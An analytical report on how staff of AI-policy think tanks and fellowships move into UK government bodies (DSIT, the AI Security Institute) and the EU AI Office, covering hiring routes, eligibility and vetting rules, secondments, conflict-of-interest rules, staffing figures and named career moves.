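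Even Arb's estimate relies on judging individual histories. A comparison with applicants who were narrowly rejected would be better, but Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published one. Those programmes included Talos, ERA and BlueDot, but not GovAI. The programmes that discussed the counterfactual asked participants what they thought would have happened without the programme. One former ERA fellow thinks it "highly likely" that they would not have their current job without the fellowship. The fellow may be right, but people are poor judges of what would otherwise have happened to them, and grateful participants probably overestimate how much they were helped.

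Most programmes already hold the data for a comparison. Thomas-Walters proposes a method called regression discontinuity, which uses the cutoff score for admission. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 80 or more. A researcher looks up every applicant on public profiles 18 months later and plots the share working in AI policy at each score. The share will probably rise with the score on both sides of the cutoff, because stronger candidates do better with or without a fellowship. If it climbs gradually to 50 per cent at 79 and then jumps to 65 per cent at 80, the 15-point jump is the estimated effect of the fellowship, since nothing else changes abruptly at 80. If that hypothetical effect held for all 50 Talos fellows, the fellowship would add seven or eight people a year to AI policy, at roughly €330,000 each if the whole 2026 budget is counted.

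The method works only if applicants just above and below the cutoff are alike. Thomas-Walters cites some evidence that they are, from one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out best had first struck the senior researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average". The rejected applicants also need sorting, as *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out. Some would have been a good fit if there had been room, while others still lack basic skills, and only the first group makes a fair comparison.

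Small numbers are a more serious obstacle. A study needs about 90 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap between 70 and 50 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. Talos had 83 alumni in 2025, and most were not close to the cutoff. It could combine its results with those of other programmes, as Thomas-Walters suggests, but would then learn less about its own programme. It would also need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores.

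Some people who run programmes doubt that they could learn what they want to know by comparing fellows with near misses. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's article, someone who works with ML4Good argued that a cohort of 15 exists mainly for its three best members, who may achieve more than the other 12 together, and that near misses resemble the weakest fellows. In reply to a similar point from another commenter, Thomas-Walters wrote that the best candidates are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both arguments have some force. A funder could use the comparison to decide whether to pay for more places, but not to judge whether the whole programme is worthwhile. Ryan Kidd of MATS added that the aim is often to get people into the field sooner. A study could measure that too, by comparing how long fellows and near misses take to find their first relevant job.

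Applicants whom Talos narrowly rejects may get into GovAI or ERA, or find a think tank job, so comparing fellows with them shows what Talos adds to the other options available. That is the right measure for a donor to Talos, but it would understate what fellowships achieve as a group.

Comparing fellows with rejected applicants, as ML4Good has said it will aim to do for its next cohort, would not isolate the effect of the training. Fellows also get introductions, a respected name on their CV and sometimes a paid job, any of which could help them get hired. Talos says its placements significantly increase the chance of a high-impact role, but it also says it gives them to its "top fellows", who would probably have done better anyway. To test the placements, Talos would have to compare fellows who had one with equally strong fellows who didn't.

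Somebody equally good might also have filled the job if the fellow had not. A commenter on Talos's appeal asked whether its fellows do more to reduce the risk from AI "than the counterfactual hire", and called this their biggest question. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, at the time of the decision, who else was on the final list and what they would have done without the successful candidate. The answer probably varies by job. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research programmes alone may produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, so a junior research post is likely to have several good applicants. A post in Brussels that requires EU citizenship, knowledge of AI and some policy experience has fewer, so a Talos fellow who gets one is less likely to have displaced someone equally good.

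## Moves into the UK government

Fellowship programmes don't publish how many of their alumni work for the UK government. Official job notices show who can join and how, and career histories show some of the people who have. Both sources cover senior people better than junior ones.

### Routes into a ministry

The civil service normally has to hire through fair and open competition, which means it advertises a post, anyone eligible can apply and the best candidate gets the job. This is the most realistic route for junior think tank employees, who have little reputation yet and may know few officials.

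There are few suitable posts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its advert for one of its two joint leaders. That leaves fewer than 100 staff across policy, operations, delivery and national security. If a fifth of them left each year (an invented rate), there would be fewer than 20 vacancies a year, many of them in operations. Other AI teams at the science and technology department (DSIT) add more posts, but they cover subjects such as copyright and the labour market as well as risk.

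The law also allows appointments without open competition. In 2024 UK AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, that the specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission responded by piloting "Class Approvals", according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). These let UK AISI hire a small number of people without open competition if the role was of an agreed type and each candidate passed technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission later raised DSIT's allowance and offered the same arrangement to other bodies. DSIT's case rested on AI and technical skills that the rest of government lacked, so the scheme helps engineers more than policy analysts.

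Another exception covers temporary posts that a department must fill quickly, and it doesn't require rare skills. Most appointments in a Commission review of exceptions were of this kind, according to Civil Service World's *Appointments row*. The review found only two technical breaches, both record-keeping failures at the Foreign Office. An analyst could enter government this way, but the route favours people officials already know, because others may never hear of the job.

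A person on secondment works in the ministry for a limited time but stays employed by their own organisation. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) seconds staff to DSIT. DSIT also runs its own DSIT Fellowship, whose 2026/27 round offered part-time secondments of 12 months. DSIT listed 33 placements in its brochure, eight of them on AI. One was for a "Frontier AI Fellow" to advise the government's chief scientific adviser on where the technology is heading and how to prepare for its risks.

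The fellowship is mostly closed to junior staff. DSIT wanted mid- to late-career experts affiliated with one of nine partner bodies, such as the Royal Society, the British Academy or the trade association techUK. A few placements had looser career-stage requirements, and one, on scientific collaboration with China, was for an early- to mid-career researcher. Applicants wrote at most 300 words on their suitability and then had a "matching conversation" with the host team. They needed the right to work in the UK and a UK employer, but not British citizenship. DSIT reimburses the employer for the fellow's time, up to the equivalent civil service pay.

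Expert advisory posts are for people who are already well known, so they are closed to anyone a year or two out of university. Henry de Zoete, Rishi Sunak's top AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, returned to government as a part-time adviser on AI and investment in DSIT, according to Civil Service World's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. By November 2026 he was one of UK AISI's two directors, as the signatures on his and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) show.

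### Applying for a policy job at UK AISI

The AI Security Institute's *Transformative AI Engagement Officer*, an advert from early 2026, describes a job that would suit a think tank analyst. The officer helps persuade ministers and senior officials to prepare for transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change how the whole economy and government work. Much of the job is turning technical findings into briefings and slides, finding out what AI will mean for each department, and preparing the institute's leaders for meetings with ministers. Interns and student assistants at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and interface prepare their own directors for meetings in much the same way.

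Applicants send a CV and a 500-word personal statement. The statement has to show that they understand AI and its connection to national security, and give examples of work they delivered in changing circumstances. Someone whose drafting was published under a think tank's name, not their own, can at least describe it here. Applicants who pass this stage have a 20-minute screening interview and then do a written exercise at home, which is the only test of technical skill. The last two stages are a 50-minute interview about their experience and a 30-minute interview with a senior civil servant, who has to approve the appointment.

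The written exercise probably favours think tank staff, who write for officials every week. Applicants must have a "deep understanding" of how advanced AI systems are built, which favours people with technical training, while experience in government or policy is only desirable. Candidates who do well but don't get the job can go on a reserve list for 12 months, and those who narrowly miss the standard may be offered a job at a lower grade, so one application can lead to a different job.

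The pay is not especially attractive. New entrants start at £40,415, the bottom of the range. This is slightly less than the Ada Lovelace Institute's starting salary for a policy researcher and far below what the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) pays its AI policy managers. The government's pension contribution of £11,708 a year makes up part of the difference.

UK AISI was more flexible about experience when it advertised for a *Strategy & Delivery Adviser*, with a salary of £44,620 to £52,090. It wanted no particular type of CV and discouraged anyone who needs to be the expert in the room before acting. The adviser manages research projects on how AI influences what people believe and do, arranges ethical and legal approvals, and reports the results to officials and AI companies. Candidates have three interviews. The first covers experience and motivation, the second combines a task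 with questions on standard civil service behaviours such as "Delivering at Pace", and the third is with senior leaders. If too many people apply, however, UK AISI uses CVs alone to decide whom to interview. A fellowship or a well-known think tank on the CV may then matter more than what the applicant learned there.

Nationality rules exclude some otherwise strong candidates. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens can qualify, as can EU citizens with settled or pre-settled status, which generally requires having lived in the UK before 2021.

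If a German and a Canadian analyst both moved to London in 2023 on work visas to join the same think tank, the Canadian could apply to be an engagement officer at DSIT, but the German normally could not, however good their written exercise. DSIT doesn't sponsor visas for the post, so the Canadian would need one that already allows the work. The position in Brussels is almost the reverse, because an EU passport is the advantage there.

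The eligibility wording for the strategy and delivery post is contradictory. It lists the usual eligible groups, contains a leftover template line that restricts some posts to UK nationals, and then invites people of any nationality to apply. Applicants outside the usual groups should ask whether they are eligible before applying.

Security vetting adds a residence test. The engagement officer needs security check (SC) clearance, which allows regular access to secret material and usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. The strategy and delivery adviser needs only the baseline check on identity and criminal record. However, UK AISI strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check, which usually has the same two-year residence requirement. The highest level, developed vetting, usually requires ten years. A British analyst who returns after three years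 at a Brussels think tank meets the nationality rule but may fail the residence test for SC clearance.

### Confirmed moves into DSIT and UK AISI

The government, an employer or the person concerned has publicly confirmed a move into DSIT or UK AISI for only a few named people. The table draws on DSIT's fellowship brochure, the Ellison Institute of Technology's *Dr Laura Gilbert* and a statement about Tom Westgarth that the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) gave to the news site openDemocracy (2026).

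| Person | Old post | New post | Year | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asiya Khan | Academic, University of Plymouth | Part-time AI risk analyst in DSIT, then in what is now UK AISI | Not stated | Academic with a doctorate |
| Andy Harrison | QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Data and AI fellow in DSIT's data protection policy team | Not stated | Three decades of experience |
| Tom Westgarth | Senior policy adviser, TBI | Secondee on AI policy, DSIT | 2024 | Senior adviser |
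| Laura Gilbert | Head of AI for Government, Ellison Institute of Technology | Part-time expert adviser on AI, DSIT | 2025 | Former director at 10 Downing Street |

None of the four came from CLTR or the Ada Lovelace Institute, but the table was compiled without a search for former staff of either organisation, so some may have joined the government. ERA and GovAI both list UK AISI among their alumni's employers, which suggests that similar moves do happen.

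A proper count would start from archived staff pages. A researcher would list everyone who worked at CLTR or Ada in a given year, look up what each person did next, and report how many could not be traced as well as how many moved into government.

Even that count would miss people. Some officials in security work don't list their employer on public profiles. DSIT publishes appointments made without open competition only at Pay Band 2 and above, so there may be no official record of a junior hire. Secondments are even harder to find. openDemocracy's *Taxpayers paid to send MoD official to work for elite bank Rothschild* reports that the Ministry of Defence lent an official to the investment bank Rothschild & Co for almost a year, and that the government doesn't publish details of such arrangements.

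Profiles can also be misleading. Khan joined a DSIT team that analysed AI risks and moved to the AI Safety Institute in an internal reorganisation, which looks like a second successful application on a CV. "AI Taskforce" is also ambiguous. It could mean the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 or the separate body that the prime minister launched in July 2026, announced in the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

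The government seems to have wanted the four people in the table for their existing expertise. Gilbert had founded the data science team at 10 Downing Street, and Harrison had spent thirty years helping organisations use data. Only Westgarth came from a think tank, TBI, which already called him a senior adviser. Their careers don't fit the pattern of junior staff learning policy work at a small organisation and then moving to a ministry.

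However, the sources would produce that result even if many juniors had moved. DSIT's brochure advertises a scheme for established experts, and journalists have little reason to investigate an officer on £40,000. The junior jobs exist, and their duties closely match think tank work. Quite possibly, most of the people covered by the "training ground" claim enter through open competition, where the public record is thinnest.

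### Movement back out

Peter Wallich, formerly a senior AI risk adviser at UK AISI, is now a senior research programme manager at the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. At UK AISI, Wallich and a colleague developed a course on advanced AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. Wallich now manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship, which trains AI safety researchers and is meant to make specialists easier to hire. Wallich took experience of teaching officials from a government body to a non-profit, which is the opposite of the move that the "training ground" idea predicts.

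Wallich told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures frustrate public sector staff, and that long vetting procedures can keep experts without a history of UK residence out of classified work. Wallich also thinks some well-meant practices, such as hiding applicants' names or giving everyone the same panel interview, can make it harder to recognise unusual technical talent. These are one former employee's views, but the vetting complaint is consistent with UK AISI's rules. Hiding names would also, presumably by design, reduce the value of personal reputation.

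Liam Wilkinson, DSIT's head of AI incubation, left the civil service on 31 March 2026 and started as principal applied AI engineer at TBI on 13 April, according to DSIT (2026).

Some people hold government and outside roles at the same time, so they don't fit neatly into a count of who joined government and who left. Jade Leung, who helped to set up UK AISI, gave up full-time roles as the prime minister's adviser on AI and UK AISI's chief technology officer at the end of September 2026. Leung became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, and also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Cabinet Office gave personal circumstances as the reason for the changes.

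### The Tony Blair Institute's secondments

TBI, Tony Blair's think tank and consultancy, is far better known than CLTR and promotes the use of AI in government more than it warns of the risks. It is still a useful comparison because the press has scrutinised its secondments into DSIT, while mostly overlooking those from smaller organisations. The original report is *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* (Shone, 2026), published by openDemocracy in March.

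TBI paid for Westgarth to work in DSIT for 11 months from November 2024. His influence on policy is less clear. Shone opens by saying that Westgarth claimed on LinkedIn to have played a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's main plan for promoting AI. But the LinkedIn text that openDemocracy quotes is about "delivering" the plan, which could mean carrying out what others had written. TBI replied that Westgarth had announced the secondment at the time, so it was never secret.

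Gilbert left Downing Street in January 2025, returned to DSIT on secondment for four months, and then became head of AI at TBI. According to openDemocracy, TBI hired her and sent her "straight back" to her old job, a potential loophole in the rules on former officials. But Gilbert told the site that the secondment came from the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation in Oxford, and that she was handing over her technical team to an interim successor. OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert* supports her account of who seconded her, describing a job at the Ellison Institute with one day a week on loan to TBI and another on loan to DSIT. LSE's *Dr Laura Gilbert* lists TBI as her later employer.

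It is normal for a ministry to want a handover from the person who built the team. The arrangement was awkward, though, because she advised the department one day a week while committed for the rest of her time to two outside organisations with an interest in government AI.

Companies have also lent staff. Faculty, a British AI firm, sent someone to DSIT for four months from October 2024. Earlier that year it had lent an employee to Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, for one day a week over two months. Labour valued this at £36,000, which openDemocracy calculated as roughly £600 an hour. Faculty later won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, but these came from other ministries, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the secondments helped. Emily Middleton, whom the consultancy Public Digital had lent to Kyle before the election, took a senior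 civil service post in DSIT after Kyle became its minister.

The important difference between these arrangements and the DSIT Fellowship is that the state refunds the employer under the fellowship, whereas TBI paid Westgarth itself. An employer that covers a salary for 11 months presumably expects something in return, even if only experience and contacts. The same would apply if CLTR paid for an analyst to spend a year in the team that regulates frontier AI. An official who relied on that analyst's advice would need to know that CLTR wants particular laws, even though it sells no software.

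### Conflicts of interest and the rules

Critics of the secondments object that people paid by outside organisations help write policy that affects their employers. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, told openDemocracy that the UK would not get a strategy for digital independence by asking TBI and Ellison Institute staff to help write it. People who leave government draw similar complaints. After Matt Clifford, previously the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities, joined the AI company Anthropic, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (Darling, 2026) objected that British startups now had to compete with a lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion.

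The government told openDemocracy that it made "no apologies" for bringing in experts from universities and industry. The Institute for Government (2022), a think tank that studies how the UK is run, had argued for recruiting more specialists from outside, even during staff cuts. It expected them to pay for themselves many times over if the civil service used them properly. UK AISI illustrates the need, since it could hardly have tested the leading models with existing ministry staff. But the argument is strongest for engineers. A policy secondee's value is harder to separate from their employer's opinions, because think tanks produce advice on what the government should do.

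DSIT treats secondments as a form of recruitment and requires all secondees to follow the Civil Service Code, whose core values are integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. A secondee from CLTR must therefore advise ministers impartially, including on proposals that CLTR has publicly supported.

The government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, last updated in October 2025, sets more detailed rules for departing officials. The rules apply for two years after a senior civil servant leaves and normally for one year after anyone more junior does. The most senior officials must apply for approval before taking any new job, and permanent secretaries, who run the ministries, normally wait at least three months before starting one. Everyone else needs approval only in some circumstances, such as when they had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years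 of service or when the new job involves lobbying the government. The department decides these cases and can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying.

A policy adviser at UK AISI who helped run a workshop with CLTR and then left to work there would have to apply, because the workshop counts as official dealings. A lobbying ban would then stop the adviser from contacting officials to influence a decision in CLTR's interest, which could rule out much of a think tank policy job for a year.

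In practice the ban can be milder. Wilkinson may not lobby the government for TBI for one year, and may not use contacts to give TBI an unfair advantage. But DSIT allowed contact with the government to maintain day-to-day relationships, and on TBI's work where it is "aligned with government policy". That second exception is hard to apply to a think tank, because its staff often support a government's aim while pressing for a particular way of reaching it. DSIT imposed a longer ban, of two years, on another official who left for the IT company Mastek, but its summary doesn't explain the difference.

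The rules cover civil servants on loan to other organisations, but they don't list people on loan to the government from other organisations. A secondee who returns to a think tank isn't taking a new job in the ordinary sense, so the rules may never apply, even though the secondee could know as much about unpublished policy as the civil servants they worked with. The Code's duties apply during the secondment, and the employer can agree to further restrictions, but outsiders usually can't see whether it has.

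Departments publish summaries only for the senior civil service, so the adviser who went to CLTR would not appear in them.

In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, called for stronger rules on jobs after government and wider disclosure of lobbying, and suggested that the Cabinet Office explore sanctions for breaches (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, 2026). In September the Civil Service Commission published the first audit of how departments apply the rules below the most senior levels, and in November it recommended changes to the rules for senior officials and special advisers. Ministers had asked for both, so some reform is likely. Longer lobbying bans would affect moves to think tanks more than most other moves, because think tank staff spend much of their time talking to the government.

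## Moves into the EU institutions

Most jobs in the EU institutions require EU citizenship. The institutions hire through several separate procedures, some of which give a large advantage to people who already work there.

### Six ways in

The most realistic job for someone from an NGO is contract agent. The European Commission hires contract agents for fixed terms, through a simpler procedure than the competitions for permanent officials. According to its vacancy notice *Make a difference* (2025), they add capacity in specialised fields that have too few officials. Anyone who meets the basic requirements can apply, and most outsiders at the AI Office probably joined this way.

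Temporary agents fill vacant posts, often more senior ones, and insiders come first. The 2025 notice was for a team leader in the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance, who would supervise legal work on high-risk systems and deal with CEN and CENELEC. Officials of any EU institution and people who had already passed a competition had priority, and the Commission would take an outsider only if none of them was the best fit. It required a master's degree in law and at least five years' experience in each of several areas, including EU lawmaking and product safety. An outsider would normally start at AD5, the lowest administrator grade, on a contract of one to three years that could be extended once by up to two years. Experience of European standardisation was "desirable". This would help a lawyer who had sat on JTC 21 for an NGO, but probably not against a Commission official who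 had observed the same meetings.

Seconded national experts usually have to come from a public authority. Norway's digital ministry, for example, sent Alex Moltzau to the AI Office on the day it opened, and he led its work on regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under supervision, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau*. Luca Massarelli, another seconded expert at the office, has worked in national cyber defence, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. The Commission can make exceptions for non-profit research bodies, so a think tank could in principle second an analyst. A campaigning NGO would struggle to qualify, and either organisation would have to keep paying the analyst's salary.

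Traineeships at the Commission and the Parliament are paid and last about five months. NGO staff can apply, but the schemes are mainly for recent graduates, so an analyst with two years' experience may see a traineeship as a step down. Trainees are not guaranteed a job afterwards, but they get to know a unit that may later be hiring.

Commissioners choose their own cabinet members, within rules on nationality and on how many must come from the Commission's staff. They can pick someone from an NGO, but in practice they need people they trust politically, and an outsider can't get the job just by answering an advert. The job normally ends when the Commissioner leaves.

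Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) also choose their own assistants. This may be the most open route for a junior person, because only one MEP has to be persuaded. The contracts end with the parliamentary term at the latest, so many vacancies open together after a European election. The next election is in 2029.

### The AI Office's call for 2027

In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for about 40 contract agents to join the AI Office's enforcement team during 2027. Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another, according to the Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). English is still an official EU language, so a Dutch analyst who works in English meets the language rule without French.

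Applicants had until 8 September to fill in a form and register in the database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office. Whenever a post becomes vacant, the Commission searches the forms and may invite the best matches to an interview, a multiple-choice test known as CAST, or both. Applicants must pass the test to be hired, but passing does not guarantee a job. Someone who registered in September 2026 might not hear back until late 2027, or might never hear back.

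Think tank experience also helps applicants less on a multiple-choice test than on the written exercise that UK AISI sets its policy applicants. With a multiple-choice test, someone who has spent two years turning technical papers into briefings can show that skill only on the application form and at the interview.

The posts depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment. A one-year contract that begins in mid-2027 continues into the new long-term budget period, so even a successful applicant can't be confident of an extension. This uncertainty matters more to someone who would have to give up a permanent job at a think tank than to someone whose contract there is about to end.

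The call has one sentence on conflicts of interest, which states only that rules on them will apply to the position. Under the EU's general staff rules, recruits must declare interests that could affect their independence. An analyst from SaferAI would have an obvious interest to declare, and the Commission might sensibly keep that person off a case against a company SaferAI had rated badly. The Commission has given some details for a more prominent appointment. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reports that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, agreed to suspend his participation in several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ends in March 2027. The Commission also promised safeguards for his return to industry but did not describe them.

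### An NGO analyst against the four profiles

Suppose an EU citizen with a political science degree has spent three years at a Brussels think tank, writing briefings on the AI Act and organising workshops. The call offers four profiles, and this analyst should choose the one that interests them most.

The ten sub-profiles for the "Technology Specialist" role extend beyond engineering. One covers forecasting, horizon scanning and scenario analysis, which is close to what the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) does. Another is for people who understand both AI and a particular area of risk, such as loss of control or biological weapons. The call sets no minimum number of years of experience for these profiles and lists knowledge of EU policy as an asset. Someone who has spent three years specialising in one risk or building scenarios would be a reasonable candidate. A generalist who has summarised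 other people's technical work would be competing with people who can run model evaluations.

The legal profile is harder to meet, even for a lawyer. It requires two years' relevant experience with a master's degree in law, or three with a bachelor's. This must include hands-on work on compliance, audits or investigations, gained in a competent authority or by advising or representing organisations that have to comply with regulation. A lawyer who has spent three years writing consultation responses for a digital rights group may know the AI Act better than most applicants and still not qualify. SaferAI's staff could perhaps argue that their advice to AI companies counts.

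This requirement makes sense for people who will build cases against large companies, because a procedural mistake can lose a case. As a side effect, it favours lawyers who have advised companies over those who have criticised them. Elinor Wahal, a legal and policy officer in the regulation and compliance unit, was previously a director at FTI Consulting, according to CERRE's *Elinor Wahal*. Wahal joined before the 2026 call but has the kind of background it describes.

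Junior think tank work overlaps most with the operations profile. Operations specialists prepare briefings, track correspondence with AI companies, and organise and follow up on meetings. Some of the roles in the call require experience in a regulatory or "comparable institutional setting", and others require experience of projects with many participants. The analyst's workshops might meet the second requirement. But operations staff support the people who investigate and decide, so the analyst would be giving up policy work, at least at first, to get into the institution.

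The paralegal profile is in a lower function group and requires a diploma in a field such as document management or public administration, plus two years' relevant experience. The analyst is overqualified for it but short of the required experience.

None of the four is a general policy job. In December 2024 the Commission had advertised for both policy and legal officers, and the policy post closely matched the profile of a think tank analyst. The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) lists its requirements as three years' experience in EU digital policy, research skills and an ability to turn findings into workable policy. The duties included writing policy papers and briefings and helping with events. The legal officers also needed three years' experience and practice in drafting legal documents, but the announcement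 did not require them to have worked for an authority or a regulated company. It listed standardisation experience as an advantage.

The change probably reflects a shift in the Office's work. In early 2025 it was helping to write guidelines and a code of practice, and from August 2026 it could investigate and fine the developers of general-purpose models. Whether think tank experience leads to a job at the AI Office therefore depends partly on when a person applies. The legal and technical profiles still include some policy work, but the hypothetical analyst, who would have been a strong candidate in January 2025, is a doubtful one less than two years later with the same skills.

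The Commission also sought technology specialists and administrative assistants in March 2024. A further call for technology specialists closed on 27 March 2026, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU Extends AI Act Implementation Deadlines, Scales Enforcement Capacity*. Apart from the one round for policy officers, the Office's external recruitment has mostly been for technical and legal staff.

### Pay and delays

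In September 2025 the AI Office was struggling to recruit, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Recent job adverts offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year (roughly €46,500 to €101,500), and EU staff pay little tax. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara said these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but were uncompetitive for AI experts, some of whom earn millions at the leading companies.

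Low pay makes it difficult for the AI Office to attract engineers from AI companies, but it is less of a deterrent to analysts from think tanks and NGOs. The bottom of the office's salary range is below an Analyst's starting salary at The Future Society, though the tax advantage may close the gap, and the top is well above what most of the think tanks advertise.

Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer. The institute campaigns on AI risk and funds Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses. Such delays probably deter NGO staff more than people with permanent jobs at larger employers. An analyst whose two-year contract ends in June, for example, can't easily wait until November for an answer.

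Nationality further limits the number of candidates. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, doubted that the AI Office had a formal requirement to balance nationalities but thought there was an unspoken political wish to do so. The job notice for the team leader encouraged applications from 15 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but reserved no posts for them. Siddhi Pal of interface said the pool of AI talent with a European nationality was very small. This shortage helps the few NGO employees who have both an EU passport and technical skills, wherever they acquired those skills.

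Senior posts took longest to fill. The job of lead scientific adviser was still open in May 2025, despite "dozens of applications" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). It eventually went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). The AI safety unit had no head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when MLex, a regulatory news service, reported the appointment of Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy.

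The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) had lobbied on these two appointments. Its paper *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, written a little over 100 days after the Office was set up, cited the British and American institutes as models because they had quickly hired well-known researchers. The Commission appointed a scientist as adviser and a policy specialist as head of unit, so CFG got about half of what it wanted. Neither man came from an NGO, but CFG had not asked for NGO staff.

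At least two AI Office staff members moved to UK AISI in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts found by Transformer. UK AISI offers higher technical pay, has looser nationality rules, and had far more initial funding (£100 million against the AI Office's €46.5 million, by CFG's figures). Two departures are not many from a staff of 125, but they matter more if both came from the small safety unit. Transformer doesn't report which unit they left.

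### How many people work there now

Published staff numbers for the AI Office differ mainly because some cover the whole Office and others only the units that enforce the AI Act. The original plan was for 140 people by the end of 2025, including 60 who already worked for the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024). The Future of Life Institute, an NGO that hoped to influence the Office, runs that website and so was helping the Office recruit.

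In June 2026 Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave newer totals in a reply to the Parliament, summarised in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower number for the unit that evaluates models. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) counted both enforcement units together. The most recent figure comes from the New York Times in late September, as reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

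| Date | Staff | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 140 planned | Whole AI Office | artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | Whole AI Office | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Whole AI Office, with over 40 in AI safety | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 36 | Unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| About August 2026 | 71 | AI safety, and regulation and compliance | Politis |
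| September 2026 | About 40 | AI safety unit | Uuk |

The Office therefore reached its planned size about half a year late. It had also told Transformer that it would recruit another 35 people by the end of 2025, for a total of about 160, but by June 2026 it was apparently still well short of that. The safety unit figures of 36 and 40 could differ because of vacancies, or because the sources counted trainees and seconded experts differently.

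Reports of the Office's planned growth may overlap. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported on 31 July that the Office was expanding by 38 people. MLex's undated report, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, mentions 53 more staff to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox. Either number may include some of the roughly 40 contract posts for 2027, so adding the figures together would probably double-count some jobs. If only the 40 posts are filled and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 110 people by the end of 2027.

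Many people outside the Commission think this is too few. The MEP Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that the two units needed at least 200 staff. In September 2026, eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech report. Their case is good, given how many companies the Office has to supervise, but think tanks also gain from a larger AI Office, because it would need more of the people they employ.

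### Confirmed moves

The table below lists people who, according to a published biography or news report, have held both a job at a think tank or NGO and an EU job that deals with AI. It leaves out anyone who came from a university, a company or a ministry. The biographies are the Bennett School's *Sabrina Küspert*, Lexxion's *Tatjana Evas* and the AI Data Analytics Network's *Laura Caroli*. Transformer reported Jan Brauner's move.

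| Person | Think tank or NGO | EU post | Year of entry | Other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrina Küspert | Fellow at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, now interface, in Berlin | Seconded expert at the Commission, then policy officer in the AI Office | Not stated | Research at Oxford; Boston Consulting Group |
| Jan Brauner | RAND, an American think tank | First employee of the AI Office's safety unit | Not stated | Research at Oxford |
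| Tatjana Evas | "Non-governmental sector", no employer named | Commission official, now working on AI policy and standards | 2015 | Doctorate in law; academic career |
| Laura Caroli | Italianieuropei, a think tank in Rome | Assistant to the MEP Brando Benifei | 2014 | Italian Parliament; doctorate in geopolitics |

Nobody in the table is known to have come from a Brussels NGO, and nobody joined a cabinet. Only Küspert came from one of the six organisations described at the start. As in the UK, senior people are more likely to have published biographies, so the absence of Brussels names is weak evidence that such moves are rare. The table also omits Talos's alumni at the Commission, whom Talos doesn't name.

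Küspert's career best supports the "training ground" idea. After a fellowship at a Berlin think tank, she negotiated the AI Act for the Commission and then moved to the office that enforces it, to work on general-purpose models. But she had also helped a large consultancy set up its responsible AI practice, and officials saw her work during her secondment before she became a policy officer. The secondment may have done more than the fellowship to secure that job, though the fellowship may have made the secondment possible.

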